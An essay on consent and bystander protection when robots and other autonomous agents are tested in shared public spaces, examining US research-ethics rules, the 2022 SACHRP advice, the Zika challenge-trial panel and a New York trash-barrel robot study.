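# Consent and protection of bystanders when autonomous agents are tested in shared spaces

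## Who the bystanders are and what consent means

Companies and universities test robots, driverless cars and AI programs in places where other people are going about their business, such as pavements, airports, roads and websites. Most of those people never agreed to take part, and many never learn that a test took place. Research ethics has a detailed doctrine of consent, but it developed around patients and volunteers, whom researchers select and can talk to beforehand. There is no settled view on how far that doctrine applies to strangers who happen to be present, or on what should protect them where it doesn't.

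An invented case shows who these strangers are. A delivery firm and a university run a small wheeled robot along a town pavement for a month to test whether it can deliver parcels to people's doors. An engineer walks behind it with a stop button. A resident is paid to order parcels and rate the service. A student stops a pedestrian and asks her what she thought of the robot. The robot's cameras film a man across the street, who doesn't notice. Where the pavement narrows, a wheelchair user has to wait for the robot to pass because she can't step into the road as other people do. A shop worker finds that the robot pulls into the shop's doorway whenever it needs to let somebody pass.

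The engineer is one of the testers. The resident signed a form and is a research subject. The pedestrian also becomes a subject when she answers the student's questions, but nobody asked beforehand whether she agreed to meet the robot. The filmed man is a bystander, and whether he is also a subject depends on legal details, such as whether he could reasonably expect that nobody would record him there. The wheelchair user and the shop worker are only bystanders, as long as nobody gathers data about them. Yet the wheelchair user bears a greater burden than the resident, who received a form, an explanation and some money.

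### Agents, tests and bystanders

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no human direction at each step. A test means running such an agent partly to find out how it behaves, whatever the operator calls the test (pilot, trial, study, evaluation). A shared space is a place, physical or online, that people use for their own purposes and that the tester does not control alone. A bystander is a person or organisation that a test may affect and that has not agreed to take part. A research subject is a living person about whom a researcher gathers data in the way the research rules define.

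Robotics researchers often define bystanders more narrowly. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a field study of a delivery-style robot in Sydney, uses the phrase "incidentally copresent persons" for people with no prior intention to engage with the robot. That definition depends on what the person meant to do, whereas the one above depends on whether anyone obtained their agreement. By the third week, the shop worker knows the robot well and may go out to watch it, which could put him outside the study's definition, but he still hasn't agreed to anything. The wider definition also covers a company whose server a software agent contacts, even though the company isn't physically present.

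Testing continues after a product launch. Suppose the firm declares its trial a success and starts selling the service. Four months later it sends new navigation software to every robot overnight. The next morning the robots run code that has never been used on that street, and engineers read the logs to see how it performs. This is another test, but there is no sign announcing it and the wheelchair user could not tell the difference. A test can also be made to look like ordinary service. Yu and colleagues put an "on delivery" sign on their research prototype so that passers-by would take it for a working delivery robot.

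### Where the rules came from

Medicine faced this problem much earlier, and the US rules on studies of people come largely from there. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set ten conditions for permissible experiments, including voluntary consent, but their code had no force in US law. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) traces what followed. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher published an article describing ethically troubling studies from the recent medical literature. In 1972 the journalist Jean Heller exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had followed 399 Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them, even after penicillin became available. Two years later the health department issued comprehensive regulations and Congress passed the National Research Act. Together they made approval by a committee,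 the institutional review board (IRB), a condition of federal research money. The Act also created a national commission to identify the underlying principles. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) set out three: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and weighing possible harms against benefits), and justice in distributing the burdens and benefits of research.

In Beecher's cases and at Tuskegee, researchers had selected the people they wronged and could have asked for their consent. Bystanders hardly figure in that history. The *2021 OHRP Exploratory Workshop*, held by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), was devoted to risks for third parties, people whom research affects but who "do not meet the definition of human subjects".

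The commission recognized that research and ordinary practice overlap. It defined research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, and practice as interventions meant solely to help a particular patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. It concluded that if an activity includes any element of research, the whole activity should be reviewed. But in a footnote it declined to make policy for "social experimentation", which is probably the category in the document closest to testing robots on a pavement.

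Whether an activity is labelled an experiment can greatly affect how people are protected. White recounts how 251 infants in the German town of Lübeck received an oral tuberculosis vaccine in 1929 and 1930, and 72 of them died of the disease. Albert Calmette, one of the vaccine's developers, had convinced a court that it was "post-experimental, routine medical treatment", so he did not have to inform the parents of the risks. A firm may escape review in much the same way by calling new software a release, without having to convince a court.

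### Consent, and why a passer-by can rarely give it

Informed consent is voluntary agreement, given beforehand, by someone who understands what will happen and what the risks are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent* adds that a person consents to someone doing a particular thing, under a particular description. A pedestrian who agrees to an interview after encountering a robot has therefore not retroactively consented to the encounter. The Belmont commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, each of which is hard to achieve on a pavement for a different reason.

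Consent first requires information. HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs* lists eight basic items that a subject should hear, including the purpose of the study, its foreseeable risks, how researchers will protect confidential records and whom to contact after an injury. An encounter with a delivery robot lasts a few seconds, which is too short to explain all of this to a bystander. Testers also don't know all the risks, because they run the test partly to discover what can go wrong.

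Telling people about a test may also spoil the result. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, ran trash-barrel robots in New York plazas and preferred not to use flyers or posters, because these might have kept some people away and attracted others who came only for the robots. The worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. *NarraGuide* (2025) describes a museum robot with a sign saying that it was recording for research. Most bystanders who noticed the robot walked away, and the researchers attributed this to the sign. But in Sydney, most passers-by also walked past a robot that looked like an ordinary delivery machine, so perhaps people mostly ignore robots. The Belmont commission allowed researchers to withhold information only if this is truly necessary, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there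 is an adequate plan to tell subjects afterwards when appropriate. It warned against confusing disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator.

Comprehension is harder still to ensure, because the tester does not know who will pass by. It may be a child, a tourist who can't read the sign, or a blind person who can't see it. The commission made investigators responsible for checking that subjects have understood, and held that this duty grows with the seriousness of the risk, but a tester can't check that everyone in a crowd has understood.

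On voluntariness, the commission worried mainly about threats and excessive rewards, and a pavement test involves neither. But a bystander, unlike a research subject, cannot refuse or leave halfway through without penalty. The wheelchair user can refuse only by staying off the pavement, and the shop worker only by leaving his job for the afternoon.

### Notice, permission and implied consent

Because consent is so hard to get, testers often rely on notice or a site owner's permission instead, and sometimes describe these as consent. Notice means telling people that a test is under way without asking for their agreement. A site owner's permission determines who may use the site. A single study can combine both with real consent. For *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), researchers filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport. They wore signs reading "recording for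 research" and fixed a similar one to the robot. The airport authority gave written permission, and the cleaning staff who guided the researchers gave consent. The many hundreds of passengers did not give consent, because the researchers considered it "not practically feasible" to ask them all.

Nobody approached the team to object, but that is weak evidence of consent, because a traveller hurrying to a gate would have had to notice the sign, read it and stop to confront a stranger. The researchers did blur faces and turn the camera away from anyone who seemed uncomfortable, and the robots were the airport's own, in daily service. But the signs were about the filming, and they did not help the mother who found a robot halted in her path, started to walk around it, and then had to pull her child almost into a run when it set off in the same direction.

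Permission from a site's owner or manager can bring safeguards. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), another paper on the New York trash barrels, records written permission from the business improvement district that manages the site, along with a certificate of insurance against accidental damage. But the manager cannot consent for the people crossing the plaza. Under HHS's *§ 46.102 Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), only a representative with legal authority may consent for somebody else, and managing a plaza or owning a shop does not give someone that authority over the pedestrians or staff there.

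Implied consent is the hardest of these ideas to define. HHS points out that the term does not appear in its regulations. It discusses the example of a postal survey whose covering material explains that returning the form means agreeing to take part, which HHS accepts if an IRB has approved the shortened procedure. Walking through a test area to the bus stop differs from returning the form because the passerby has read no explanation and would have walked there anyway.

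### Minimal risk

Exposing people to risk without their consent is not always wrong. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, observes that a driver imposes a tiny risk of death on each pedestrian he passes and does not need permission to do so. The concept of minimal risk in research rules is meant to capture this everyday level. A study meets it if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than those of daily life or of routine physical or psychological examinations. A finding of minimal risk can allow an IRB to relax the consent requirement.

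The definition leaves two gaps when applied to a pavement. First, it is unclear whose daily life sets the standard. Blocked pavements are an ordinary part of a wheelchair user's day, but that should not count as a reason to block them a little more. Second, a risk that is minimal for each person can still predictably hurt somebody when many people are exposed to it. Suppose each encounter with a robot carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury, which most people would call minimal. A hundred robots that each pass a thousand people a day produce 100,000 encounters daily, and so on average an injury every ten days.

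### Why testers leave the laboratory

Bystanders are hard to ask for consent, but testing only in a lab has drawbacks. One is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Yu and colleagues tested in the city because they could not fully observe spontaneous reactions in their earlier laboratory work. Conditions in shared spaces also change. In the airport study, a robot was sweeping an empty gate area without trouble until a plane arrived and the disembarking passengers surrounded it. A cleaning supervisor had to drive it out by hand. Bu and colleagues had prepared for many kinds of failure but still struggled to steer their robots in a straight line through the streets.

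The second reason is that dangerous events are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the main safety problem of driverless cars to this rarity combined with the enormous number of ways traffic can vary, so that even millions of test miles may miss the situation that matters. Simulation has weakened this argument somewhat. Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company, can now generate scenes as unlikely as a tornado or an elephant on the road. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, compared with billions of miles in simulation. But a simulator needs a model of how people react, and often nobody knows yet how they react to a new kind of machine.

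Bu and colleagues also argue for early public trials because, without them, cities may write their rules only after companies have put robots everywhere, which could expose more people to more risk. They encourage researchers to take even cardboard prototypes into the field. This is a good way to find faults, but strangers will be nearby when the faults appear. The Belmont commission's test seems the right one to apply. Researchers should first establish whether they need to involve people at all, and then cut the risk to what the purpose requires. As simulators improve, testers should have to explain what they can learn on the street that they can't learn in simulation.

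Consent alone, then, cannot sort acceptable tests from unacceptable ones, and a fair judgement of any particular case needs answers to five questions.

1. Whom does the test expose? On the pavement this includes the wheelchair user and the shop worker as well as the people on camera.
2. Who decided to expose them: the firm, an ethics board, the town, a site owner?
3. What did the tester tell them, and did they hear it in time to do anything about it?
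4. What limits the risk? A stop button counts only if the person holding it can react fast enough.
5. What happens after harm? Somebody has to stop the test, tell the injured person what happened, and pay.

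## US research ethics rules and people who are not research subjects

The Common Rule, which governs research on human subjects, is the US regulation that comes closest to answering these questions. HHS, the US health department, and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted it in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it stayed almost unchanged until a 2017 revision, which dealt largely with stored health data and tissue samples. The rule has no provisions about machines in public places. Whether it protects someone near a robot depends on whether the test is research, whether that person is a human subject, and whether a federal agency is involved.

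### When a test is research

Section 46.102 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The definition expressly includes testing and evaluation, so an engineering trial can qualify, depending on its purpose. A university team that wants to publish how pedestrians react to robots is doing research. A firm that wants to know why its robot gets stuck at one particular kerb probably isn't, because the answer is useful only to the firm. Many tests fall between these cases, because a firm can use the same results to repair its robot and to write a paper.

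An activity that meets the rule's definition of research is research even if it belongs to a programme with another purpose, so calling a trial a service doesn't by itself take it outside the rule. A few activities are excluded regardless, including journalism, authorized national security operations, and the collection of information by a criminal justice agency solely for an investigation. Filming a crowd with a police drone is therefore not research if the footage is collected only for an investigation.

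### When a person is a human subject

A living person becomes a research subject if researchers obtain information about her through an intervention or interaction with her and then use or analyse it. She also becomes one if they obtain or use private information that identifies her.

An interaction is communication or contact with the researcher, such as an interview. An intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. A research robot on a pavement arguably changes the environment of everyone who has to walk around it in this way. If the researchers also measure how far each pedestrian steps aside, those pedestrians are subjects, even if nobody speaks to them or knows their names.

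Private information covers behaviour in settings where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. People can rarely expect this on a street, so filming alone will usually not make a passer-by a subject. The information must also be identifiable, meaning that the researcher can readily work out whose it is. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators doubt whether this standard still protects privacy, because AI makes it easier to re-identify people. Federal agencies must re-examine the standard at least every four years.

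Both routes require information about the person, which excludes many people whom a study affects. In September 2021 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the rule, held a workshop on these people. In OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), Daniel Nelson, a former director of human research review at the Environmental Protection Agency, described scientists who want to put air monitors on diesel tractors to study what farmers breathe. They collect nothing about the farmers driving the tractors, so the object of study is the tractor and the air around it. In another of his examples, a professor studying how managements respond to complaints wrote to 200 leading restaurants, falsely claiming that a diner had caught food poisoning there. A chef or waiter could have lost their job because of the letters.

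An engineer could make the tractor argument about a robot, saying that the study is about the robot and that pedestrians are only part of the conditions it drives in. If the engineer records only the robot's speed, battery and braking, that argument is probably correct, and the pedestrians would have no status under the rule, however close the robot came to them. A team can therefore reduce the number of its subjects by recording less, without making the test any safer.

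### Whom the rule binds

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, if the department has formally made the rule applicable. In practice this mainly means federally funded research. The rule can cover private as well as public institutions, so a robotics firm with a federal research grant has to comply. A firm that funds its own trial usually does not, so most company tests fall outside the rule. Product safety regulations do not by themselves make the rule apply, although a department may extend it to other research that the department regulates.

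Medicine has a second set of rules that fills much of this gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates trials that a company needs to get a drug or medical device approved, regardless of who funds them, but a delivery robot doesn't need FDA approval.

The main sanction is also financial. Agencies may not spend federal funds on research that breaks the rule, and they can withdraw their support from a project. Institutions promise compliance in a document called an assurance. OHRP announced a revised assurance form in its *February/March Newsletter* (2026), partly to clarify that the HHS regulations apply to research that HHS supports or conducts. A university can still choose, as its own policy, to send all its studies to its IRB.

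### Exemptions and the waiver of consent

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. The exemption that looks most useful for a pavement study covers surveys, interviews and the observation of public behaviour, including video, as long as the researchers protect people's identities or disclosure would not harm them. It applies only if the study involves nothing else. Filming how people use a crossing would probably qualify, but sending a robot over the crossing to see what they do would not, because that is an intervention. Another exemption covers brief, harmless behavioural interventions, but only with adults who agree beforehand, and passers-by have not agreed.

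The usual route is therefore a waiver. Under §46.116(f), an IRB may dispense with informed consent if it finds and documents that a study meets these conditions:

1. The risk to subjects is no more than minimal.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the study with anonymous data instead.
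4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards.

A study of a small, slow robot on a wide pavement could meet all of these conditions for waiving consent. Stopping every pedestrian for a consent discussion would make the study impossible, footage with blurred faces may be as useful as footage with clear ones, and a researcher can hand out leaflets at the end of the block. A heavier or faster robot may pose too much risk to qualify. An IRB can also keep part of the consent procedure and alter the rest, for example by letting researchers ask for consent only after people have encountered the robot.

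A separate waiver in §46.116(e) is easier to obtain because it does not require minimal risk. It covers studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve. It was probably not meant for machines, but a city testing robots that deliver meals to housebound residents might try to use it. The IRB would still have to find that the risks to subjects were reasonable.

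### Risks to subjects and risks to others

Consent is only one part of IRB review. Before approving a study, the board must also find, under §46.111, that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. The board also weighs the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce, so it can count benefits to people who are not subjects, such as safer robots in the future. But the criteria do not mention risks to those people, such as a shop worker beside a robot's test route.

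Section 46.108(a)(4) requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others" to the IRB, the institution's officials, the funding department and OHRP. If a university's robot unexpectedly swerves into a shop doorway and hurts a worker, the university has to report this even though the worker is not a subject. OHRP then assesses whether the corrective action is adequate, according to an April 2026 HHS notice on incident reports.

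Read literally, neither provision clearly applies if the researchers knew beforehand that the robot might hit the shop worker. An IRB need not consider that risk before the test, and the reporting duty covers only problems that nobody anticipated. Under §46.113, an IRB can suspend a study if the researchers break its requirements or if the study causes unexpected serious harm to subjects, but injury to a bystander is not an explicit ground. An IRB can still protect bystanders by writing protections for them into its approval and suspending the study if the researchers ignore them.

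### The 2022 advice on people who are not subjects

In March 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the health secretary, recommended that IRBs identify and try to minimize risks to people whom research could harm even though they are not its subjects. Its recommendation, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, avoids the word "bystander" because the word suggests physical presence, and some of these harms happen at a distance. Its examples include the sexual partner of a man in a vaccine trial, visitors to a student room with experimental recycled water, and people whom a researcher's wearable camera happens to record.

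The committee limited the duty to risks that are more than minimal, and proposed judging those risks by their probability, magnitude, foreseeability and causal proximity. These four criteria also fit robots reasonably well, although the committee did not apply them to robots.

Probability is how likely the harm is. A robot that squeezes through the queue at a bus stop is more likely to bump into somebody than one that crosses an empty car park. Magnitude is how severe or extensive the harm would be. A five-kilogram robot may bruise an ankle, whereas a hundred-kilogram robot can break an old man's hip.

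A harm is foreseeable if somebody could have predicted it, even if it was unlikely. The committee adds that a harm nobody has seen before ordinarily isn't foreseeable, even if it later turns out to be common. If a robot froze at kerbs in earlier trials, its testers can foresee that it will one day block a ramp while a wheelchair user is still in the road. If new software makes it drive towards small children, perhaps nobody could have predicted that. This is a weakness in applying the advice to robots, because they are often tested to find unknown behaviour. An IRB can't list such risks, but it can require precautions that work against many of them, such as a low top speed and a person with a stop button.

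Causal proximity is how directly the harm follows from the research. A robot that knocks over a cyclist harms him directly. If a hospital then gives him a drug that makes him ill, the study is only a remote cause. The harm to couriers who lose their jobs because the robots succeed is more remote still, and §46.111 already instructs IRBs to ignore the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. A harder case is a pedestrian who steps into the road to get around a stalled robot and is struck by a car. SACHRP treats a harm that depends on a chain of events as remote, but an IRB should count this one because the chain is short and predictable.

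The minimal-risk threshold probably matters more than any of the four dimensions. Most small delivery robots would fall below it, so the IRB would not routinely consider risks to bystanders. This saves work on studies that endanger nobody, but it also leaves small risks unreviewed, and these add up over many encounters.

### Mission creep

Researchers and institutions often object that IRBs already do too much. Boards have taken on financial conflicts of interest, medical privacy and ethics training, and critics call this "mission creep". Each new task takes time from the boards' purpose, protecting subjects. The regulations do not clearly authorize boards to review risks to people who are not subjects, and a safety office may already review those risks.

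SACHRP agreed that the concern was legitimate but said it did not justify ignoring people at risk. It noted that many IRBs already consider such risks and that the regulations do not forbid this. The Belmont Report also recognized that research can affect subjects' families and society at large. The committee's strongest example was Tuskegee, where from 1975 the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis through the men in the study. To limit the burden, the committee proposed the minimal-risk threshold and let IRBs rely on specialists, such as the committees that oversee radiation and dangerous microbes.

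This is a good answer to the claim that bystanders are not an IRB's concern, but it is less convincing on expertise. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist, but none of them has to know about robot safety. The board may invite an engineer to advise it, although the engineer can't vote. A university without a robot safety committee would have to develop that expertise somewhere, and the IRB may not be the best place.

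The advice has not become a rule. The text of §46.111 in force in June 2026 still covers only risks to subjects. OHRP does not appear to have adopted the advice as official guidance, although SACHRP sometimes calls it guidance in the document. SACHRP can no longer pursue the matter, because HHS terminated the committee on March 31, 2025. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that HHS disbanded 77 advisory boards that year, more than a quarter of the total. Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote that OHRP had also shrunk to about 10 staff, from about 40 at full strength. An IRB may still follow the 2022 advice but is not required to.

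Ethics codes other than the US regulations share no common standard for bystanders, and range from barely considering them to protecting them more strictly than participants. Canada's policy for publicly funded research states that risk may involve harm to "participants or others". Australia's national statement requires ethics committees to consider close contacts and other non-participants when they review animal-to-human transplants. The international guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences note that research can disrupt care in a community or stigmatize groups, but critics complain that they recommend little more than sensitivity to these harms.

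### The Zika panel

A US panel had already faced the question in a case where the danger to bystanders was severe. In 2016, researchers proposed deliberately infecting healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. Researchers have long run such experiments, called human challenge trials, with influenza and malaria. Two possible funders, the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, asked the independent panel whether a Zika trial could be ethical.

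Volunteers in a Zika challenge trial could consent to being infected, but they might pass the virus to other people through sex or mosquitoes, and infection in pregnancy can damage the brain of the fetus. *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017) cited a US registry of more than 400 pregnancies in which 6% of infected women had a fetus or infant with birth defects, rising to 11% among those exposed in the first three months of pregnancy. Isolation was the obvious precaution, but nobody knew how long it had to last. Researchers had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, but most challenge trials confined volunteers for no more than 10 days.

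The panel argued that third parties deserve especially strong protection. They usually have not consented and may not know they are at risk, and researchers may not know who they are. Some, such as children, can't protect their own interests. The panel also worried about public trust, because people react particularly badly to risks that others impose on them. It concluded that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to "near-zero". Malaria and dengue trials could meet this standard by isolating volunteers until they tested negative. For Zika, the panel wanted better evidence on transmission first. It also suggested enrolling only women, because male volunteers could expose partners who knew nothing of the trial. Women could use reliable contraception, and their own consent would cover the risk of pregnancy.

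In February 2017 the panel found that a Zika trial could be justified in principle but that the conditions for one were not yet met. Two of its members, Franklin Miller and Anne Drapkin Lyerly, explained in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika* that vaccine developers were already planning field trials, and that it was unclear whether a challenge trial would speed up vaccine development enough to justify the risk to volunteers and bystanders. One of the investigators complained that the panel had "slammed the door on progress". Miller and Lyerly replied that the panel had no power to block a study, and that its judgement depended on the state of research at the time.

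They were right on that last point. The outbreak had largely ended by late 2017, which made field trials impractical. *Peculiarities of Zika Immunity and Vaccine Development* (2022) describes how a challenge trial came to seem useful after all. The researchers enrolled women who were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, required them to use contraception, and kept them as inpatients while the virus was in their blood. Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023) reports that by October 2023 they had completed the first trial and begun to study men. Volunteers tolerated both strains well, according to *Human challenge models for vaccine development* (2025).

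In *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research* (2018), the panel's members also proposed a standing procedure for additional review of studies that endanger bystanders and whose value to society depends heavily on circumstances. According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, a small group drawn from a national database of reviewers would judge the trial, recommend precautions and publish its opinion.

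The near-zero standard is much stricter than the minimal-risk threshold that SACHRP later chose. It would be excessive for a robot that might brush against someone, but it seems about right for one heavy enough to crush a child. The panel's demand for evidence also applies to robot tests. Testers can measure a robot's stopping distance on a closed site before testing it near bystanders, much as the Zika researchers could study transmission before infecting anyone.

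### A robot study under the Common Rule

Suppose the delivery firm and the university from the pavement example run their month of tests in a US town, on a federal grant, and want to publish how pedestrians respond to the robot. They analyse video of the people directly in its path and ignore everybody else in the footage. The study is research, and the grant brings it under the rule, including the firm's part in it. The rule treats the people on the street very differently from one another.

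| Person | What the researchers do | Status | Protection under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident who orders parcels | Collect her ratings | Subject | Informed consent beforehand |
| Pedestrian who gives an interview | Analyse her path and her answers | Subject | Consent to the interview; a waiver could cover the encounter |
| Pedestrians who step aside | Analyse their paths | Probably subjects | IRB weighs the risk and may waive consent |
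| Man across the street | Film him but ignore the footage | Probably not a subject | No consent; no explicit review of risk |
| Wheelchair user who has to wait | Record nothing about her | Not a subject | Report only after an unanticipated problem |
| Shop worker in the doorway | Record nothing about him | Not a subject | Report only after an unanticipated problem |

If the researchers decided to time how long the robot holds people up, the wheelchair user would probably become a subject, and the IRB would have to ask whether waiving her consent adversely affects her rights and welfare. As long as the researchers don't measure her delay, the IRB has no explicit duty to consider it. Even an IRB that followed SACHRP's advice would probably not help her, since a short wait is hardly more than minimal risk. It might well help the shop worker if the robot were heavy enough to injure him.

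If the robot injures the shop worker, the university may have to report the accident, but the Common Rule does not require anyone to compensate him. Even research subjects have no right to compensation under the rule. In studies above minimal risk, researchers only have to tell subjects whether compensation is available. The shop worker would have to rely on ordinary injury law or any insurance the testers carry.

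After the grant ends, the firm may keep operating the robot on the same pavement at its own expense, with new software and no university partner. The Common Rule would then normally not protect anyone in the table, including people who were research subjects the month before.

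## Trash barrel robots in New York plazas

Researchers at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, have run a real study much like the invented one and published unusually frank notes on it. In 2022 and 2023, Bu and colleagues put two robotic trash barrels in two plazas, Astor Place in Manhattan and Albee Square in Brooklyn, for about 20 hours in all. Each robot was a 32-gallon (120-litre) barrel on a platform with motors from old hoverboards, and a camera on the rim filmed in every direction. The robots rolled up to people at the plazas' tables, who could throw in their rubbish.

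This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a machine that appears to act by itself. Two researchers sat near the edge of the seating area and steered the two robots with small gamepads, while a third interviewed people. The team wanted to see how the public would treat such robots without any explanation.

### Who agreed, and when

The researchers asked for consent only from people who had engaged with a robot, and only afterwards. Once the encounter had clearly ended, an interviewer asked for permission to use the video and ask a few questions. People gave verbal consent, which was recorded. The team avoided signed forms because the main risk was a leak of records linking people to the study, and a signature would have been the only such record. That was true of names, but the robots had already recorded people's faces and voices.

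Many people who used a robot were probably never asked for consent. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* reports 274 interactions at Astor Place but only 65 interviews. Some people used a robot more than once, and one interview could cover a group, but the gap is still large. People who disliked the robots also tended to leave or decline an interview, so those with the most reason to object to the footage were the least likely to hear about the study.

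The team did not ask passers-by for consent. It cited the conventions of field research in public and judged their encounters with the robots to be trivial. Those reasons may not satisfy the Common Rule. The researchers annotated implicit interactions as well as explicit ones, so people who merely steered around a robot may also have been research subjects. If so, the team needed a waiver to study them without their consent.

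The papers report that the IRB relaxed the consent requirement, but they cite §46.116(e)(2), which looks like the wrong paragraph. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), paragraph (e) is the separate waiver for public programmes, while the findings the papers list, such as minimal risk, belong to the general waiver in paragraph (f). Older numbering doesn't explain the mismatch, since CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations*, a university page with the earlier wording, has the general waiver in paragraph (d). The citation was probably a slip, and the board may well have made the right findings.

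Even with the right letter, subparagraph (2) would not cover consent after the event. It lets a board change what researchers tell people, but not the requirement in paragraph (a) to obtain consent before involving them. The encounter therefore needed the full waiver in (f)(1), and people's later consent covered the interview and the use of their footage. The papers also leave out the two waiver conditions that would have helped the passers-by most, which are to use anonymous data where possible and to inform people afterwards where appropriate.

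### Filming people who would rather not be filmed

The researchers put cameras on the robots and fixed two more high on the wall of a coffee shop, where most people didn't notice them. Bu and colleagues recommend hiding cameras, partly so as not to alert "individuals who may wish to avoid being recorded". They limit this advice to countries where recording in public is legal, as it generally is in the US. But the advice is ethically objectionable even where recording is legal, because it withholds information from the people who would act on it.

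Some people noticed the robots' cameras, and fourteen raised privacy concerns in interviews. One called the cameras "perhaps non-consensual", and several wanted to know whether anyone kept the footage. The researchers did, and *SSUP-HRI* (Bu and Ju, 2024) offers about 15 hours of it to other researchers. The paper doesn't mention blurring faces. It illustrates possible uses of the footage with a language model's description of two men at a table, including the colour of their shirts. In Sydney, by contrast, Yu and colleagues blurred the identifiable features of people their cameras caught by chance.

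One man at Astor Place followed a robot around, pointing at it and asking passers-by who was responsible, but nobody could tell him. After a pedestrian said "I love them", he pulled the robot over and walked off. The researchers assumed he took it for a surveillance device. A label with the university's name and a phone number would have answered his question, though it might not have calmed him. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* recommends that future robots have signs or symbols showing who owns them, what they are for and what happens to the footage.

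### Stopping the robots

The robot's motors could run only while the operator held down a button on the gamepad. Releasing the button stopped the robot at once, so dropping the gamepad would also stop it. Bu and colleagues chose this design because they thought an ordinary emergency button made little sense on a robot that moves around.

This works only as long as the robot receives the signal. In early tests, a robot could go out of range just before the stop command arrived, and its motor controller would keep carrying out the last command. The researchers therefore used a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller that resets with each new command and shuts down the motors if none arrives for one second. The system has to keep sending commands even while the robot stands still.

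These are sensible safeguards for a slow robot, and other teams could easily copy them. They do not take effect instantly, though, and a robot at walking pace covers more than a metre in a second. The team also told controllers to keep the robots in sight and not to accelerate towards people at short distances.

Keeping the controllers hidden worked against some of this. The robots had no stop button for bystanders, and a bystander who wanted a robot to stop could not see whom to ask. The team bought the smallest gamepads it could find, and controllers complained that the tiny buttons hurt their fingers. Bu and Ju report that controllers hid the gamepads, or wore sunglasses so that people could not easily see where they were looking. When one robot got stuck, the other pushed it free to keep up the appearance of autonomy, and a girl who saw this asked whether the robots were fighting. The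 controllers called in a colleague only if both robots got stuck or one lost its connection.

### Permission from the plaza's manager

Each plaza was in an area looked after by a business improvement district, an organisation funded by local property owners. The Village Alliance gave permission for Astor Place and Downtown Brooklyn Management for Albee Square. The researchers first proposed robotic chairs, which might have been a hazard, but the discussions at Astor Place led them to use trash barrels instead. People would not need to touch the barrels, and the manager expected the barrels to help the janitors rather than replace them. Both districts had security staff on site during the day.

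After the team temporarily moved the robots to a triangular traffic island, many people complained that they were a danger. The island was an open plaza, but it had a subway entrance in the middle and several pharmacies nearby, and the robots disrupted people's settled ways of crossing it. Bu and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how people use a place before choosing it.

That is good advice, but the episode also shows why a manager's permission is a poor substitute for the views of the people in the plaza. Someone hurrying to a train risked tripping over a robot, but could complain only once it was in her way, and complaining was harder because the robots' controllers were hidden.

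Managers also have their own interests, and Bu and colleagues mention that press coverage suited the collaborating organisations. They found business improvement districts the most approachable hosts, whereas parks could involve a long official review. A team in a hurry will tend to choose the host that agrees fastest, even if another has considered the risks more carefully.

### The case for and against hiding the controllers

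Bystanders sometimes started talking to the controllers about the robots without knowing who the controllers were. The controllers could not claim ignorance, because lying would have turned the project into a deception study, but volunteering the truth would have spoiled the illusion. After consulting the university's IRB office, the team decided to say that the robots were part of a university study and that the researchers would gladly answer further questions offline.

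The answer was honest, but only people who happened to speak to a controller heard it. Bu and colleagues concede that hidden controllers could count as deception even if nobody lies. That seems right, because a researcher who conceals a gamepad so that people will think a robot is autonomous is trying to give them a false belief, even if he says nothing.

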